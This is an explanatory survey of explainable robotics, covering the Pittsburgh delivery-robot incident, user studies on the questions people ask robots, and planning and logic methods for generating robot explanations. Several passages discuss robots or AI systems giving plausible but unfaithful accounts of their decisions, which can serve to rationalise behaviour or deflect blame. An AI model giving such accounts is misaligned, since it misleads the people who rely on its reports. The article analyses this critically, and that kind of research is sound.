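# How robots explain and defend their actions to people

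## What a robot is asked when someone asks it why

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots can tell people why they act as they do. Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020) proposed the name in *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, though engineers had been trying to make machines explain their decisions since the 1970s. The need for explanations is clearest where a robot shares space with people who never chose to use it.

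On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing the four-lane Forbes Avenue when she found a delivery robot on the kerb ramp ahead of her. The robot, a knee-high, four-wheeled machine made by Starship Technologies, didn't move as the walk signal ran out. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She escaped by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported that the university paused its tests within two hours of her posts on Twitter. Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, told TribLive that a Starship robot had sat in a kerb ramp in front of her for three light cycles. The tests resumed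 after Starship changed its software, and the service was running by January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

The obvious question for the robot was "Why did you stop there?", but Ackerman had no way to ask it. Others later gave conflicting answers. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) wrote in *Explaining in Time* that Starship had designed the robot to wait on that spot until it had a signal to cross. The company's spokesman told The Pitt News that its robots should wait behind the ramp, and blamed a mapping error at that one intersection. In both accounts the robot was waiting to cross, but they differ on whether anyone intended it to wait on the ramp, which is what mattered to Ackerman.

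Bystanders have gained little since. In 2026 an Uber delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a Philadelphia street. When she called around, nobody seemed to know which government agency, if any, took complaints about the robots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026).

### Explanation, justification, interpretability and legible motion

An *account* is anything a robot says about why it acted, whether or not it is true or good. An *explanation* is an account of why the action happened, such as "I was waiting for the crossing light." A *justification* is an account of why the action was right or permissible, given by naming the norm or value the action served. A *norm* is a rule or expectation about what people or machines should or should not do in a given setting. The norm "Robots must not cross against the light" would justify the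 robot's waiting, but not its choice to wait on the ramp.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a justification differs from an explanation because it need not describe how the decision was made. Arnold and colleagues warn that designers can therefore use the language of justification to rationalise behaviour that no norm guided. They also think that an explanation with no reference to norms can mislead. Their example is a robot with a low battery that stays still to avoid hitting a child who is blocking its charging station. An explanation that left out the child would make it seem that the robot had simply failed to recharge.

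*Interpretability* is a looser word. Miller uses it for how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats it as a synonym of explainability. Setchi and colleagues tie it to what an expert user can perceive. The narrower sense is more useful here. A system is interpretable if a specialist can read its internals and see what produced the output. A Starship engineer with access to the robot's map might have found the error in minutes, but that would not have helped a person in the road.

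*Legible* motion involves no words at all. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated it from predictable motion, with which earlier writers had often run it together. Motion is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would have expected that path. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out from the path so far. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the measure as

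$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

where ξ is the path, T its duration, and P the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal g* after watching the motion up to time t. The function f gives early moments more weight, so a path scores well if it gives its goal away soon. The two properties can conflict. Between two objects side by side, a straight reach is efficient and predictable but leaves the target in doubt, while an early curve to one side is less efficient and more legible.

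When a robot is stopped, people can't infer its intentions from its path. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. They propose making robots understandable mainly through motion, with other cues where the motion is ambiguous, as it was in the stop on Forbes Avenue.

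### Faithful and plausible accounts

A robot's explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action, and *plausible* if a listener finds it believable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software that made this distinction for machine learning, shows how easily a system can have one without the other. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will convince readers, but there is no guarantee that its output matches the decision it accompanies. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

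Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause if the aim is to win a person's trust. It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to the decision process, because nobody can observe that process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

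### The questions people ask

Most research in the field concerns why-questions, but people want to know many other things too. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and asked what they would want to ask the robot. The 1,893 usable questions fell into 12 categories. The largest, at 21.4 per cent, was questions about details of what the robot had done, while why-questions made up 9.8 per cent. The table pairs examples from the study with questions of the same kind that someone might have asked in Pittsburgh.

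| Kind | From Wachowiak and colleagues | At the kerb ramp |
|---|---|---|
| What | Did you power off the washing machine? | What are you waiting for? |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | Why did you stop there? |
| Why not | Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first? | Why didn't you wait behind the ramp? |
| What if | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | What will you do if someone needs the ramp? |
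| What next | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? | When are you going to move? |

Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question, on a scale from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, including what-if questions, rated highest, with an estimated mean of 4.01. Why-questions rated second lowest, at 3.58. This is weak evidence that why-questions matter little, because people ask why mostly when something has surprised them, and little in the study was likely to surprise participants. The videos showed no accidents or breaches of social norms, only a few of the written reports included a failure, and no participant was personally caught up in a problem.

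"Why" is also ambiguous. Miller uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas designers make ball bearings round so that they roll. Someone who asks a robot "Why did you stop there?" may want the mechanism (a wrong point on a map) or the purpose (to wait for the light), and giving one doesn't help a person who wanted the other.

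### What social science says about explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers had missed.

When people explain something, they answer a *contrastive question*, "why this and not that?" Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. People often leave the foil unstated. Only 28 per cent of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected stated a contrast. Whether an answer is any good depends on the foil. If Ackerman meant "why stop rather than cross with everyone else?", the light is the answer. If she meant "why on the ramp rather than behind it?", the light doesn't answer her question, because the robot would have waited for it in either place.

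A robot that can identify the foil has an easier job, because it can cite only the causes that differ between what it did and the foil, and leave out those they share. Without a foil, it faces something close to a demand for all the causes. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that every why-question implies a contrast, and hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. A person whose way is blocked is unlikely to be asking for that reason.

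Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They are practised at picking one or two causes from a very large number, and psychologists have identified some of the biases that affect their choice. Statistics seldom satisfy them. A listener told that "robots stop on this corner 90 per cent of the time" would still want to know why. Explanation is social too, in that one party passes knowledge to another in something like a conversation, adapting it to what it believes the other already knows.

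All four findings come from studies of people. Whether they apply to robots depends on whether people expect the same of a robot as they do of a neighbour.

### What different robots have available to report

A robot can faithfully explain why it acted only if its controller contains a reason it can report, and that depends on how its makers built the controller.

Some robots use an explicit planner, a program that has a model of what each action requires and changes, searches through possible sequences of actions, and selects one that reaches the goal. If the planner records its search, it can report the goal, the alternatives it evaluated, the predicted result of each, and why it selected the one it did. It can also answer a question such as "why didn't you go round?" by making a new plan that includes that alternative and comparing it with the original.

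A *BDI robot* uses explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). It can name the belief and the goal that led it to adopt a plan, such as believing the light was red and having a parcel to deliver. This is close to the way people talk about each other. It can explain much less about why its sensors led it to that belief, or why the programmer attached that plan to that goal.

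A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many of the housework robots in widely seen company demonstrations use one. Engineers can save the images, the instruction, the motor commands and the network's internal numbers, but none of those numbers is labelled as a goal or a reason. Some models write a reasoning trace before they act, but experiments are needed to establish whether that text drives the movement. Developers can also attach a language model to answer questions for the robot. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without logs of what the robot did, such a model may make up its answers.

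Many working robots mix these designs. Arnold and colleagues describe the Forbes Avenue robot's plans as implicit in its map, with no concept of blocking somebody. A perfect log might have recorded the robot's position and its wait for the signal, but it could not have recorded a decision to obstruct a wheelchair user, because the robot had no way of representing such a decision.

### From proof traces to explainable agency

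The first machines to answer "why" were expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that gave advice by reasoning from hand-written rules. The medical system MYCIN let users ask "How?" and "Why?". It interpreted "How?" as "how did you reach this conclusion?" and replied with a record of the rules it had applied, known as a proof trace. It interpreted "Why?" as "why are you asking me that?" and replied with the goals it was still working on. Both answers took almost no extra work to produce because they came directly from the reasoning. Later systems edited the trace, for instance by cutting what the user probably already knew.

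These traces were about as faithful as an account can be, but they served most users badly. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, gave four reasons. The explanations were structured like the rule base, often in an order that a person could not follow. They were long-winded, repeating steps and including internal arithmetic. They gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. And they were not adapted to what the user expected or knew. An engineer looking for a faulty rule could tolerate these problems, but a patient or a benefits claimant could not.

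"Why not?" was harder still, because a trace lists only the rules that fired. Recording the rules that failed to match would not have solved the problem, since there are indefinitely many reasons why something did not happen and nearly all of them are irrelevant. The program needs a way to tell which one the person cares about. Gilbert concluded that designers should treat explanation as a dialogue rather than a finished item that the computer delivers on demand. The user could interrupt, object and say what was already clear, so that user and system would build the explanation together.

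Expert systems mostly explained single conclusions, but a robot acts over minutes or hours, and its plans go wrong along the way. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named such a machine's ability to account for its actions afterwards *explainable agency*, and divided it into four abilities. The agent must explain the choices it made while planning, including the options it rejected. It must report what it did, in as much detail as the listener requires. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. And it must put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. The agent can do none of this unless it stores its decisions as it makes them, so Langley and colleagues called for an *episodic memory*, a record of the states, actions and values it considered, with its reasons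 for choosing.

They conceded that an agent with all four abilities might still perform poorly, and that the field lacked clear criteria for judging one. Researchers now defend at least five criteria. One group holds that a robot should give reasons as people do, by citing what it believed, wanted or valued. Others, including Arnold and colleagues, who demand accuracy about causes, purposes and norms, hold that an account must above all be a true report of how the robot decided. Researchers in automated planning tend to say that an explanation succeeds when it removes the mismatch between the listener's model of the task and the robot's. Those who study argument consider an account good enough if it holds up against the challenges a listener can raise. Some hold that a robot must justify its actions by norms that the people around it share.

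## The view that robots should give reasons as people do

In 2017 Maartje de Graaf, who studies human-robot interaction, and the psychologist Bertram Malle argued that robots should explain their actions in the terms people use for one another. People assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so, in Miller's summary of the argument, will expect the agents' explanations to use the same conceptual framework as human ones. If a friend asks someone why she went to the fridge, she says that she wanted milk and thought there was some left, rather than describing her neurons. De Graaf and Malle want robots to give the same kind of answer, a *reason explanation*, which cites what the agent believed, wanted or valued.

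People don't want reasons for everything a robot does. If a robot accidentally knocks a cup off a table, they expect a plain cause, such as a slipping wheel, and talk of the robot's goals would only confuse them. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, conclude that to explain itself as people expect, a robot must be able to tell its intentional actions from accidents, and to give reasons for the actions and only causes for the accidents. They contrast this with the usual practice of making a robot's algorithms more transparent, in which researchers often rely on their own intuitions about what counts as transparent.

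### Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour

The proposal is based on Malle's 1999 theory of how people explain human behaviour. According to the theory, people distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour and explain unintentional behaviour by its causes. They can explain an intentional action by citing the agent's reasons, the causal history of those reasons, or the factors that enabled the action to succeed.

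*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that is asked to clear the used cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups where they are. The accompanying table gives an invented explanation of each type for the robot's behaviour.

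| Type | What the speaker cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason (belief) | Something the agent took to be true | It went to the dishwasher first because it knew the door was shut. |
| Reason (desire) | Something the agent wanted | It went there first because it wanted to put the cups straight in. |
| Reason (valuing) | Something the agent liked or disliked | It went there first because it dislikes opening doors with its hands full. |
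| Causal history of reasons | Whatever gave the agent its reasons | It went there first because its programmers had seen too many broken cups. |
| Enabling factor | Whatever made success possible | It got the door open because its gripper fits the handle. |
| Cause | Whatever brought about an unintended event | It dropped a cup because the handle was wet. |

A causal history explanation can cite factors the agent did not take into account. "It was programmed to" is an example. It is true of nearly everything a robot does, so it gives the user almost no idea why the robot did one thing and not another.

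Speakers also choose whether to use a mental verb. "Because it knew the door was shut" and "because the door was shut" can express the same reason. Malle counts both as reason explanations, and calls the first *marked* and the second *unmarked*. A robot can therefore give its reasons without saying that it knows, sees or wants anything.

### Zerilli's defence

An explanation in familiar terms is of little use if people can't judge from it what the machine did. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that an explanation is often enough for assessing whether a decision was justified if it has something like a belief-and-desire structure and tracks the system's behaviour. The paper discusses programs that score prisoners or sort images, not robots, but the argument carries over.

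One argument for this view is that when a machine takes over a person's job, the standard for explaining its decisions should stay the same unless something about the machine calls for a different one. Nobody can trace a decision through a judge's brain, yet courts accept the judge's stated reasons. Zerilli imagines a council that votes to ban tall buildings. Residents would learn far more from a sentence about what the council wanted to protect than from scans of its members' brains taken before the vote.

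A made-up reason can be just as short as a true one, so the explanation must also match the system's behaviour. A person should be able to use the stated beliefs and goals to predict, much better than by chance, what the system would do with other inputs. If those predictions fail, the stated reasons were probably not the real ones. The reasons can still be far simpler than the mechanism. Zerilli cites a tool that US law enforcement agencies use to score offenders. It takes in 137 variables, but researchers could predict its scores from two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

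Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of its training photographs of wolves had snow in the background, and the network came to rely on the snow. A reason explanation would say that the network believed snow indicates a wolf and that this picture had snow in it, so it concluded that the animal was a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject that reason without looking at the numbers inside the network. The explanation lets a person with the relevant knowledge judge whether the decision was right.

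Some cases need more than the kind of reasons people give. Engineers who have to repair a system must know how it works inside. In other cases the reason is clear, but nobody knows how to interpret it. One medical program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, which seems absurd without the explanation that doctors treat them more aggressively.

Zerilli does not require an explanation to be faithful to how a system works. If a program scored prisoners by age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race, an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli would still value it if it predicted the scores. Zerilli also assumes good faith, arguing that the systems in question are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption was reasonable for the image classifiers of 2020, when Zerilli wrote the paper, but it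 needs evidence for a robot that runs on a large general-purpose model.

### What people say, and what they expect to hear

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested De Graaf and Malle's premise that people explain machines much as they explain each other. In the first, 54 people each watched short overhead animations of seven traffic scenarios from a set of 14. The researchers told them where a blue car in each animation was going. Participants then described what the car did, explained why it took those actions over others to reach its goal and how the situation had influenced it, and described changes to the scenario that would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

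In the second study, the researchers showed these texts, without the plain descriptions, to a new group who did not know the car's goal. They recruited 382 people and kept 356 after attention checks. Each person rated 13 explanations of one scenario for quality, trustworthiness and how much they dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions.

That last rating was the best predictor of both quality and trustworthiness. Whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no detectable difference. Gyevnar and colleagues also found signs of purpose in 138 of the 361 plain descriptions, though nobody had asked for it there. But the most common sign was some form of "wait to", which is weak evidence that the writer was thinking about a mind.

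The results favour reasons, but they don't show that people prefer reasons to mechanisms. People rated explanations of how the situation had influenced the car as highly as explanations of why it chose its actions. They rated both slightly higher than the counterfactual texts, but that comparison was not quite fair. The question about purpose was why the car did one thing over another, so it already contained a contrast. The counterfactual question required only a changed scenario, which is barely an explanation. Also, 73 per cent of the explanations mixed at least two types.

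Earlier experiments had found that people were more satisfied with counterfactuals. In one, a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and participants preferred to hear that three units would have kept the person under the limit, rather than that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a car driving in traffic as an agent, but not a program applying one simple rule.

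Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked what people would expect a robot itself to say. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's HSR, which has a gripper but looks little like a person; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each participant wrote the explanations they would expect for ten actions, such as making coffee or watering a plant. Kopecka and Such judged that the explanations attributed mental capacities to the robot in 64 per cent of cases for HSR, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. Almost all of these involved perceiving, wanting or thinking. Of the 1,800 explanations, four mentioned a feeling and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. Participants who saw HSR were the most likely to write about sensors and scanning.

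These percentages include sentences without a mental word. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire, in keeping with Malle's unmarked reasons. The figures therefore show that people expect a robot to give reasons, but not that they expect it to say "I saw" or "I want". Kopecka and Such also point out that what people expect may differ from what they would prefer or find useful.

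However, people explain the actions of robots and humans somewhat differently. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) gave 664 Americans a short story in which a human or one of five robots offers them a parking space, in some versions with ten dollars for taking it. Participants then explained why the offer had been made. They cited mental states less often for every robot than for the human, and did not cite them more often when the robot looked more human. They were more inclined to mention a robot's programming or say that it was doing its job when it offered only the space, and turned more to its intentions and desires when it added ten dollars. This supports de Graaf and Malle's view more than it weakens it, because people mostly ask for explanations when something seems odd.

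Listeners also differ over which reasons they want. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment in which a humanoid BDI robot explained its actions by citing either its goal or the beliefs behind them. Adults favoured the goal-based explanations significantly more than children did. Kaptein also filmed a robot and a human actor coping with distressing situations, and found that people mentioned emotions when explaining the behaviour of both, though slightly less for the robot. Household chores are less likely to provoke emotion, which may be why feelings were so rare in Kopecka and Such's answers.

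Explanations that people prefer do not necessarily make them more likely to follow advice. In another of Kaptein's experiments, children aged 6 to 14 with diabetes used a health-support system for two and a half to three months. To Kaptein's surprise, they followed its suggestions more often when it gave no explanation.

### When people want an explanation, and how long it should be

Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wachowiak and colleagues, which found that people expect robots to explain errors and unexpected behaviour but not routine success. They went on to ask what such an explanation should contain. They recruited 33 people through universities and gave each of them several household scenarios in which a robot did something unexpected. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied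 the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

Participants also rated six explanations of each action, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The surprising action only | 1.53 |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 |
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
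| The robot's current beliefs, at length | 3.88 |
| The robot's current intentions, at length | 3.34 |

The low score for goals differs from the results from Delft and the car study, probably because the listeners differed in what they already knew. Someone who has told a robot to load the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that it is loading the dishwasher. The people who rated explanations of the blue car did not know where it was going, so hearing its purpose told them something new. Whether a robot should cite a belief or a goal seems to depend on which one the listener doesn't know.

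In their car study, Gyevnar and colleagues found that longer explanations got higher ratings, while Wang and colleagues found in their kitchen study that extra material lowered ratings. But the short explanations in the car study were often perfunctory ("It just followed the directions" scored about 2 out of 5), and the extra material in the kitchen study was deliberately irrelevant. The results suggest that a robot should include only the facts that made a difference to its action, rather than aim for a fixed length.

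The kitchen study was small and used written scenarios. Most participants were aged 25 to 34, and all came from academic institutions. The link between surprise and wanting an explanation fits the earlier finding, but the exact ratings are less reliable.

### Two algorithms for a BDI robot

Wang and colleagues turned their results into two algorithms, one for detecting actions that will surprise the user and one for choosing what to say about them. Both rely on how a BDI robot stores its plans. Each plan has a trigger, context conditions that the robot must believe are true before adopting the plan, and a body that lists the steps. A step can be a single action or a smaller plan. For example, "store the used cup" contains "open the dishwasher if needed".

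To detect surprises, the robot keeps a set N(a) for every action *a*, containing the actions that the user would expect to come next. Designers can fill these sets in advance with natural pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. When the robot adopts a plan, it works through the actions in order:

1. It takes an action and the one that follows it.
2. If the following action is in the expected set, it moves on to the next pair.
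3. If not, it marks the following action for explanation and adds it to the set, so that the same pair will not count as a surprise again.

In symbols, for each action *a* at position *i* in the plan:

$$a_{i+1}\notin N(a_i)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{explain } a_{i+1}\ \text{ and set }\ N(a_i)\leftarrow N(a_i)\cup\{a_{i+1}\}$$

The sets are a crude model of what the user expects. A robot that starts with empty sets will explain every new sequence once. It can keep separate sets for different people, which is useful when one person has asked for the kitchen to be cleaned and another doesn't know why the robot is going there. The method assumes that one explanation is enough, since the robot treats an action as expected after explaining it once. The published loop compares only actions within one plan, so it never checks the first action of a new plan against what the robot was doing before.

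Just before the robot carries out a marked action, the other algorithm builds the explanation:

1. It collects the context conditions of the current plan and of every larger plan that contains it.
2. Starting from the marked action, it goes forward through the plan until it reaches an action that would change one of those conditions.
3. It returns the conditions, together with the actions from the marked one up to the one that makes the change. If no action changes any of them, it returns the whole of the remaining plan.

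The set of conditions is

$$\Gamma=\gamma(\pi)\cup\bigcup_{\pi'\in P(\pi)}\gamma(\pi')$$

where π is the current plan, P(π) the larger plans above it, and γ the context conditions of a plan. (The formula in the paper covers only the larger plans, but the accompanying description includes the current one.)

In the kitchen, the marked action is driving to the dishwasher. One condition is that the dishwasher door is closed. The next action, opening the door, changes that condition, so the search stops there. The robot might express the result as "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." This gives the relevant fact and the immediate intention but leaves out the rest of the cleaning.

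The algorithm's explanations are not always so short, because it cuts off the list of actions but includes every condition. A robot working several levels down in its plans would report the conditions of every level, although the survey showed that people find long lists of beliefs less useful. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, with a simulated household robot. They have not yet tested its explanations on users or on a physical robot.

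### Crediting robots with minds they lack

The main objection to this view is that mental words imply too much. If a person says "I saw the cup", a listener can assume that she would also have noticed the cat next to it, but a robot's vision software may have registered only the cup. The underlying difficulty, which Thellman and de Graaf call the *perceptual belief problem*, is that robots perceive the world differently from people, and people may not readily understand how.

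Although Gyevnar and colleagues favour giving reasons, they warn that a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" would probably make people see the car as more human, with effects that are hard to predict. They add that a company could use such language after a crash to draw attention away from its designers. If the robot on Forbes Avenue had said that it wanted to cross safely, that statement would not have revealed the mapping error that the company later blamed.

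Mistakes can concern more than what a robot sees. A *first-order* belief is about the world, such as a robot's belief that a ball is under a red cup, while a *second-order* belief is about somebody's mind, such as its belief that a person is trying to trick it. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) note in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* that researchers have given little attention to second-order beliefs about robots.

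Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video online. In it, a man or woman distracts Pepper, a humanoid robot, and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot is looking away. Nineteen per cent of participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it, though robots arguably have no such beliefs. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources, so the mistake may affect how people deal with it.

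The experiment shows that some people credit robots with too much, but it is weaker evidence against reason explanations, because the researchers compared participants by what they read into the robot, not by the words the robot used to explain itself. Mental language might make the mistake more common, but a well-chosen explanation might equally correct it.

An explanation can also fail because it fits a human's life but not a robot's. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied this experimentally in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*. *Phantom costs* are the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer is too generous and isn't explained well enough. Among humans, a good explanation can remove them. For example, people are wary of a very cheap flight, but less so if they learn that the seats are uncomfortable.

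Participants saw a picture of a person or a Nao robot holding a box of cookies. The speaker said that it had been eating with friends, had some cookies left over and would like to offer one. In half the cases, it also offered two dollars to anyone who ate the cookie. Among the 292 people in the final analysis, the story about friends scored 5.45 out of 7 for plausibility when it came from the human and 2.75 when it came from the robot. People who found the story less plausible suspected bad intentions more, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to take the cookie.

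Lebrun and colleagues did not vary the excuse, so they can't rule out that people who were already suspicious rated it as less plausible. Still, the gap between human and robot is very large, and designers who copy human explanations word for word will probably run into problems.

Defenders of reason explanations can accept most of this. Thellman and de Graaf answer that people cannot help attributing minds to robots, so avoiding mental language will not prevent mistakes. It would be better to help people attribute beliefs and goals that fit what the robot does. A robot could say what it has failed to detect as well as what it has detected, and describe objects so that people can identify them. Kopecka and Such suggest that it could use less humanlike terms when people are likely to overestimate its abilities, especially if it looks very human.

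The cookie experiment fits this answer, because people found it hard to believe that a robot eats and has friends. A robot could instead have said that its owner had baked too many cookies and wanted them eaten. That is also a reason explanation, but it doesn't imply that the robot lives like a human. Lebrun and colleagues recommend explanations that match what people think the robot can do.

Zerilli requires an explanation to track behaviour, so words such as "knew" and "saw" can be judged by how well people who hear them predict what the robot will do. Saying "It knew the door was shut" is harmless if listeners then predict the robot correctly, but harmful if they assume that the robot also knows a child is leaning on the door. Gyevnar and colleagues measured how satisfying people found explanations, which leaves open whether talk of purpose helps anyone predict what a car will do. A researcher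 could test the effect of wording directly by giving the same reason to two groups, as "I saw that the door was shut" to one and "my camera detected a closed door" to the other, and then asking both what the robot would do if the door were made of glass.

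## The view that a robot must report how it really decided

Arnold and colleagues, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, argue that an account explains a robot's action only if it accurately reports what produced the action. Zerilli, by contrast, would accept a reason that predicts a machine's behaviour even if the machine doesn't work that way. Arnold and colleagues object that if nothing ties the account to the decision, a robot can count as "explainable" and still deceive everyone who asks. They reject any story fitted to the behaviour afterwards, however plausible, as well as a true account that comes too late to help anyone.

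### Causes, purposes and norms

An account of an action can't list every cause, but it must be right about the causes it names. Arnold and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of science to show why a good prediction isn't enough. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. But the pole causes the shadow, and the shadow does nothing to make the pole as tall as it is. Similarly, someone can find a pattern that predicts what a robot will do without finding what in the robot makes it do so.

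The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose someone said that Zerilli's image classifier recognised wolves by their faces. That explanation would predict the classifier's answers well as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. Zerilli's test would expose the mistake if somebody tried a husky in snow. Arnold and colleagues want explanations that also hold in cases nobody has thought to try.

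They think accuracy about causes matters at least as much when a robot fails as when it succeeds. A robot may drop a cup because its gripper is faulty or because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to let go. An onlooker sees the same broken cup either way. To tell the two causes apart, the robot needs some record of what it was trying to do.

An account must also be accurate about purpose. Saying what goal an action served tells people what to expect next. For example, a robot that was looking for a ball in one corner would have looked in the opposite corner if the ball had been there. Arnold and colleagues accept that predicting a robot is sometimes more useful than having an explanation, such as when a person and a robot work on a task together, but they don't want the prediction to be called an explanation.

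Their third criterion is norms. If a robot breaks a rule that people expect it to follow, the robot's account should include the other rule or goal that made it do so. The norm it cites must have actually guided the action. For example, a robot that says it is "helping people cross the street" needs something in its program that represents helping.

### Explaining in time

Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander tried to call the police by pressing its buttons, but the robot couldn't call for help and continued its patrol. The bystander needed to know that immediately. A full audit of the robot's software would have been accurate but useless at that moment.

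Their solution is for the robot to give a short answer first and let the person ask for more. An answer like "That would have broken a more important rule" is imprecise, but it can still be a true report of the decision. The robot also has to limit the time it spends on explanations, because working them out uses computing power and may delay its task. It need not explain every swerve in a corridor, where people pass each other without speaking.

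*Timing Matters*, a study of when autonomous systems should explain themselves, reports that earlier research found explanations given before an action improve trust and understanding, but that the best timing is still uncertain, especially as people's mental workload varies.

### Writing the robot's rules as formulas

To meet their own standard, Arnold and colleagues use a robot whose goals and norms are written down as formulas, which the robot uses both to choose its actions and to explain them. The formulas are in *linear temporal logic*, a language for saying when things must be true. It has four main operators:

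- Gφ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- Fφ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true at some point.
- Xφ, "next": φ is true at the next step.

Their running example is a simulation called ShopWorld. A robot goes to a shop for its owner, who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for either but not for both. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave. It has two rules, which apply to each object *x*:

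$$\text{Bring it home:}\quad F(\text{leftStore}\wedge\text{holding}(x))$$

$$\text{Don't steal it:}\quad G\,\neg(\text{leftStore}\wedge\text{holding}(x)\wedge\neg\text{bought}(x))$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Under the first formula, the robot should at some point be outside the store with the object. Under the second, it should never be outside with an object it hasn't bought. An "until" rule might require it to stay in the store until it has bought the watch.

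A common alternative is to give the robot a numerical reward for good results. Arnold and colleagues prefer formulas because a person can read and correct them, and because a formula can refer to what happened earlier. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't do that unless designers add a memory by hand. The robot can handle only rules whose success or failure shows up after a finite number of steps. It could not handle a rule to hold something infinitely often, with gaps of any length, because no finite shopping trip could show whether the robot had obeyed it.

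### Priorities and weights

The owner's two wishes conflict with the ban on stealing, so the robot needs a way to decide which rule to break. Each rule has a priority and a weight. Priorities separate rules that nobody should trade against each other. For example, Arnold and colleagues say that no number of forgotten guests' names would justify killing one guest. Weights determine how the robot trades off rules of equal priority. If one rule has a weight of 3 and another of the same priority has a weight of 1, the robot will break the lighter rule twice, but not four times, to avoid breaking the heavier one once.

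In symbols, the cost of a course of action τ at priority level *p* is

$$V_p(\tau)=\sum_{i:\,z_i=p} w_i\,k_i(\tau)$$

where *k*ᵢ is the number of times τ violates rule *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that rule and *z*ᵢ its priority. The robot compares two courses of action at the highest priority first, and considers a lower level only to break a tie.

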